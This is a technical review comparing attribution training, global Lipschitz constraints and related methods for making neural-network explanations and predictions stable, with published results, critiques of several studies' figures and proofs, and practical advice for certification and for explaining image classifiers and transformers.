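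The ResNet-18 experiment is also less deep than it sounds, because Li and colleagues trained only the final linear layer, which has 5,130 parameters, of a network already trained on ImageNet. Their algorithm caps one factor of the bound for unusual test images, so their intervals can be narrower than the theorem allows. The theory also drops terms proportional to the square of the radius.

An example's self-influence, $\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)$, is large when the example is unusual for the training set. Its square root multiplies the width of the interval in the bound, but self-influence can also help find mislabelled examples without any certificate. When Li and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, the 20% of images with the highest self-influence contained 94.1% of the mislabelled ones.

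## Choosing between attribution training and a global Lipschitz constraint

Attribution training makes explanations harder to change but gives no guarantees about them. A global Lipschitz constraint guarantees stable predictions, and in two studies the constrained networks also had better explanations. But both studies changed more than the constraint, and no published experiment appears to compare the two approaches directly.

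### What each approach provides

| | Attribution training | Global Lipschitz constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | none, only resistance to the attacks tried | a certified radius for each prediction, but none for its gradient map |
| Cost | from almost nothing to hundreds of extra gradients per batch | a new network, longer training and lower accuracy on hard tasks |
| Explanations it helps | mainly the kind used in training | SHAP, RISE and SmoothGrad by proof, gradient maps only in experiments |
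| Depth | no bound to loosen, but some penalties become hard to train | the bound stays near 1 if every layer preserves length |

A global Lipschitz constraint suits deep networks better than attribution training does. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports training networks of up to 1,000 convex potential layers without normalisation or gradient clipping, whereas Chen and colleagues' attribution penalty made training less stable even in much shallower networks.

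The example of $\sin(kx)/k$ showed that a Lipschitz bound doesn't stop gradient maps from changing abruptly, so any benefit to those maps has to be measured in trained networks.

### Stability across retrained networks

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained on slightly different data explain the same image in the same way. This differs from attribution robustness because the input stays fixed and the network changes. They split the training images into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the attribution map from the network that had not seen it with the maps from the other four. They measured the distance between two maps as 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman rank correlation.

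One of their scores, MeGe, is high when networks that classify an image correctly also produce similar explanation maps for it. The other, ReCo, is high when the maps differ more between a right and a wrong network than between two right ones. For each distance threshold, they take the share of pairs below it in which both networks are right, add the share of pairs above it in which only one is right, and subtract 1. ReCo is the highest result over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

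The table gives ReCo on CIFAR-10, where all the networks were about 78% accurate. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input.

| Explanation | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
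| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

MeGe also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++. These are large gains, but the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers and one dense layer, and its activations and pooling differed from the ResNet-18's. A much shallower network may give more repeatable maps even without a Lipschitz constraint.

The scores have weaknesses too. ReCo, as printed, can depend on a single pair. Suppose both networks are right in 80% of the pairs, and one network is wrong in the pair with the largest distance. A threshold just below that distance scores $0.8+1-1=0.8$. Fel and colleagues mention similar results when averaging over thresholds, which is much less sensitive to one pair. The published MeGe figures don't match their formula, $1/(1+\text{mean distance})$. The distance is at most 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5, but the value given for the ResNet-18's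 gradient maps is 0.45.

### Gradients that point to the nearest boundary

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason why gradients could make good explanations in some 1-Lipschitz networks. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, they train a 1-Lipschitz score $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{-}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{+}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,m-yf(x))\big],$$

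where the first two averages run over the negative and positive classes. These two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. For 1-Lipschitz functions, the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance over which one class can be moved onto the other, a quantity from the theory of optimal transport. The last term penalises images whose score is on the wrong side or within $m$ of zero, and it changes the transport problem slightly.

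The best transport plan pairs each image $x$ with a partner $z$ in the other class. For an optimal $f$, the scores of the two differ by exactly $\|x-z\|$, the most that a 1-Lipschitz function allows. The score must therefore change at the maximum rate all the way along the line from $x$ to $z$, so the gradient at $x$ has length 1 and lies along that line. If the optimal $f$ also classifies both images correctly, the score reaches zero after a distance of exactly $|f(x)|$, at the point

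$$x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

No boundary point can be closer, because a 1-Lipschitz score can't fall to zero over a shorter distance. The gradient therefore gives the direction of the nearest decision boundary, and the score gives its distance. For example, if $x=(3,4)$ has its partner at $(-3,-4)$ and $f(x_1,x_2)=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, the score at $x$ is 5 and the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 5.

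Serrurier and colleagues require $m$ to be less than twice the smallest distance between the classes, but this condition is not strict enough. If each class has one image, the two images are a distance of 1 apart, and $m=1.9$, then scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same loss as scores of 0.5 and $-0.5$. Both solutions are optimal, but the first puts both images in the same class. For this pair, the result holds only if $m$ is below 1.

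Even where the theorem holds, the gradient can be unstable. Suppose one class lies close to 0 and the other close to $-2$ and 2. An optimal score is $1-|x|$, with boundaries at $-1$ and 1. The nearest boundary is on the left at $x=-0.01$ and on the right at $x=0.01$, so the gradient reverses between these points, and both explanations are correct.

The theorem does give the map a clear meaning. The map shows how to change the image to get the other class. Following the gradient far enough turned a handwritten 0 into a 5 and opened closed mouths in photographs of faces. On ImageNet it didn't produce convincing changes, perhaps because a thousand classes make the transport plan hard to define.

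### Explanation scores and agreement with people

Serrurier and colleagues compared these transport networks with ordinary networks that had the same number of layers and units. The table gives results for plain gradient maps. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a group of pixels and the drop in the score when random values replace those pixels. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after a small random change to the image.

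| Dataset | Fidelity, transport | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, transport | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Faces (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The transport networks did better in every row. But an instability of 0.60 means a rank correlation of only 0.40 after a random change of length at most 0.15, and an attacker could probably lower it further. As the theory would suggest, the transport networks' gradient maps are more stable than ordinary ones but still not stable in absolute terms.

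Serrurier and colleagues also argue that transport networks don't need SmoothGrad, because its maps barely differ from plain gradient maps. On Fashion-MNIST and faces, the two maps were much closer in the transport networks than in ordinary ones. But on ImageNet, the distance between them was almost the same as in the ordinary network ($3.7\times10^{-8}$ against $4.3\times10^{-8}$), and the transport network's fidelity was 0.240 for the gradient but 0.001 for SmoothGrad.

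The most striking result is the agreement between the networks' gradient maps and maps made by people. In the ClickMe dataset, volunteers marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. The table gives the rank correlation between the volunteers' maps and each network's gradient maps, divided by the average agreement between people.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
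|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Transport network | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Transport network, twice the parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The transport networks scored higher than over 100 other networks, including the one trained on human maps. They were 6 to 9 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 and took three to six times as long to train, although they run at a similar speed once trained. Agreement with people is a different property from stability, and a map can match what people look at without showing what the network uses. The fidelity scores are better evidence of what the network uses.

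### Whether the constraint deserves the credit

The transport networks differed from the ordinary ones in loss, activations and normalisation, as well as in the Lipschitz constraint. The theorem about the nearest boundary depends on the transport loss, so the constraint alone may not have produced the better maps. Béthune and colleagues had already found that the settings of the loss largely determine how a 1-Lipschitz network trades accuracy for robustness.

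Training an ordinary network with the transport loss can't settle the question. Without a Lipschitz constraint, the network can multiply all its scores by 10, which also multiplies the gap between the class averages by 10, so the loss may have no minimum. A workable test would train the same 1-Lipschitz network once with the transport loss and once with cross-entropy. The earlier study by Fel and colleagues comes closest to the cross-entropy half, since Serrurier and colleagues note that it did not use transport networks. Its results suggest that the constraint helps without the transport loss, but the study's shallow architecture could also explain them. The two studies also share an author and a software library, so they are not independent.

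Other kinds of training can also improve gradient maps. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes cleaner maps from adversarially trained networks. In one comparison, Serrurier and colleagues use images that contain a digit and an irrelevant block. The block contained 48.4% of the top 30% of pixels for an ordinary network, 29.9% for an adversarially trained one and 32.9% for a transport network. Adversarial training was therefore slightly ahead at this threshold, although they conclude that the transport network did best. The figures for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks come from an earlier study, so small differences mean little.

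None of these studies compares attribution training with a Lipschitz constraint. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested several ways to make attributions robust, but none of their networks had a Lipschitz constraint. The closest comparison in the transport study is a network trained on human maps, but that training aimed for agreement with people, not stability. A fair test would train the same architecture with the same loss under each method alone and both together, then attack all the resulting maps in the same way.

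### Training for a local constraint around the data

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) proposed a compromise between attribution training and a global Lipschitz constraint. Their classifier maps an image $x$ to a short vector $\phi(x)$, called an embedding, and picks the class whose prototype is closest in the embedding space. The prototypes are images, so the closest one serves as the explanation of the prediction.

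Let $w^+$ be the nearest prototype of the correct class and $w^-$ the nearest of any other class. A correct prediction can't change while the embedding moves by less than

$$\epsilon(x)=\tfrac12\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(w^-)\|-\|\phi(x)-\phi(w^+)\|\big),$$

because such a move changes each of the two distances by less than $\epsilon(x)$. If $\phi$ has a local Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ around $x$, the prediction is safe within a radius of $\epsilon(x)/L$ in the input, as long as that radius stays inside the region where $L$ holds.

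Their training method encourages a small $L$ near the data without enforcing it. For each training image $x$, they add Gaussian noise to get a neighbour $x'$ and penalise

$$\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2-L^2\|x-x'\|^2\big).$$

This needs only one extra forward pass per batch, far less computation than adversarial training. They then freeze the embedding and fit one prototype per class.

The penalty clearly helped only on MNIST. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.20, the classifier trained with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while every network trained without it fell to almost zero. The average Euclidean perturbation needed to change a prediction rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 0.194 with and without the penalty, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 79.2% to 76.5%. On Imagenette, the perturbation rose from 0.387 to 0.414, within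 the variation between runs, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen call the robustness empirical, not certified. Their target was $L=0.032$, but 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it. On Imagenette, raising the penalty weight from 10 to 100 cut the violation rate from 55% to 13% but also lowered accuracy from 66% to 31%.

Random neighbours also miss the steepest directions. A random step in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image has, on average, about 0.028 of its length along any given direction. An embedding that stretched one direction by a factor of 1 and all others by 0 would therefore show an average stretch of about 0.028, which is what they measured on MNIST. Its Lipschitz constant would be 1, about 31 times the target of 0.032. With $\epsilon(x)=0.05$, the formula would give a radius of 1.56 for $L=0.032$ but only 0.05 for the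 true constant.

The study doesn't measure the stability of explanations. It uses one prototype per class, so every image assigned to a class gets the same prototype as its explanation. The explanation is therefore coarse, and it changes only when the prediction does.

In early experiments, they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

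### A proved prediction radius on images

If a team must prove that its image classifier's prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of 36/255, tightening the bound of an ordinary network is unlikely to be enough. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) bounds the Lipschitz constants of three ordinary ReLU classifiers of increasing size on CIFAR-10. The lowest bounds were 851, 7,230 and 178,000, while a sampling method estimated the constants at between 0.6 and 2.2.

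The team should build a 1-Lipschitz network from length-preserving layers and train it with a loss that targets the required radius. The transport networks have higher ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, but they are not a ready substitute because Serrurier and colleagues set $m$ to only 0.05 there and don't report certified accuracy.

After training, the team should recompute every layer's norm in high precision and use the product as $L$. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) does this for its own networks and finds that $L$ differs from 1 by at most 0.000025. Correcting for the difference lowered some certified accuracies by 0.01 points. With $L=1.000025$, an image with a margin of 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.177, above the required 0.141. The team should also allow for rounding error and attack the certified images, since a successful attack within the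 certified radius would prove the certificate wrong.

With a global Lipschitz constraint, you can certify that a certain share of test images is classified correctly and that no perturbation up to 36/255 can change those predictions. For the best network on ImageNet, that share is about 41%. The guarantee doesn't cover the gradient maps.

If the team also needs explanations with guaranteed stability, it can use SmoothGrad with more noise. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $L=1$, the exact map of one class score can change by at most 0.23 when the input moves by 36/255. This bound is useful only if the map's norm is much larger than 0.23, and with this much noise, the map describes a heavily blurred version of the network.

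### Stable gradient maps from an existing deep classifier

Suppose a hospital has an accurate deep network for scans and shows doctors a gradient map with each prediction. Singh and colleagues cite a study as evidence that such maps can help. Retina specialists in that study were more accurate with both predictions and maps than with no assistance. Switching to a 1-Lipschitz network would mean training a new one, which would probably be less accurate, and the ImageNet results suggest that its gradient maps could still change a lot.

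Averaging the gradients over noise is the natural first step because it doesn't change the network. If the maps are still too unstable, the hospital can fine-tune the network with adversarial training, then try an attribution penalty if that isn't enough. A higher learning rate is a less certain choice because Mehrpanah and colleagues tested it only on networks trained from scratch and left pretrained transformers to future work.

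The hospital should first decide which changes matter, such as the noise between two scans of the same patient. It should then measure how much the maps change under random noise of that size and under an attack designed for the chosen method. It also needs to check that accuracy has not fallen and that removing the highlighted pixels lowers the score more than removing random ones. Without the pixel-removal check, a map that is the same for every scan would pass.

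The resulting claim is empirical. For example, the hospital might say that on 500 test scans, none of the attacks it tried reduced top-100 overlap below 80% at the stated perturbation size. If the hospital needs a proof, it has to certify a smoothed map instead of the original gradient. Anani and colleagues' method certifies the ranking of individual pixels in a smoothed map, and *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) proposes another certificate for smoothed maps.

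### Explanations for a large transformer

Neither approach currently offers much for a large transformer. The known Lipschitz bounds are too large or the constrained models perform too poorly, and in tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues, training that stabilized gradient maps often failed to stabilize attention maps.

A practical method is to remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. A vision transformer that divides a photograph into 196 patches needs 197 runs, one for the full image and one with each patch removed. For text, the parts can be words or sentences. The method measures the model's behaviour directly and doesn't need access to its weights. However, removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter only together.

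Repeating the explanation on inputs that ought to be equivalent, such as reworded questions or slightly cropped photographs, tests its stability. Ten versions of the photograph require 1,970 runs. Changes in the explanation are most worrying when the output stays the same. The Local Surrogate Stability metric, which *There is More to Attention* applies to vision transformers, is based on this idea. Comparing the results with those of a random explanation shows how much overlap arises by chance.

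The user can claim that the explanations kept a stated share of their top-ranked parts across the tested versions. This is evidence about the tested inputs, and it assumes that nobody built the model to mislead the explainer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but looks fair when LIME or SHAP explains it. The attack exploits the unnatural inputs that these methods create. A user who doesn't trust the model's supplier should therefore also compare the model's outputs on realistic pairs of inputs that differ only in the sensitive feature.
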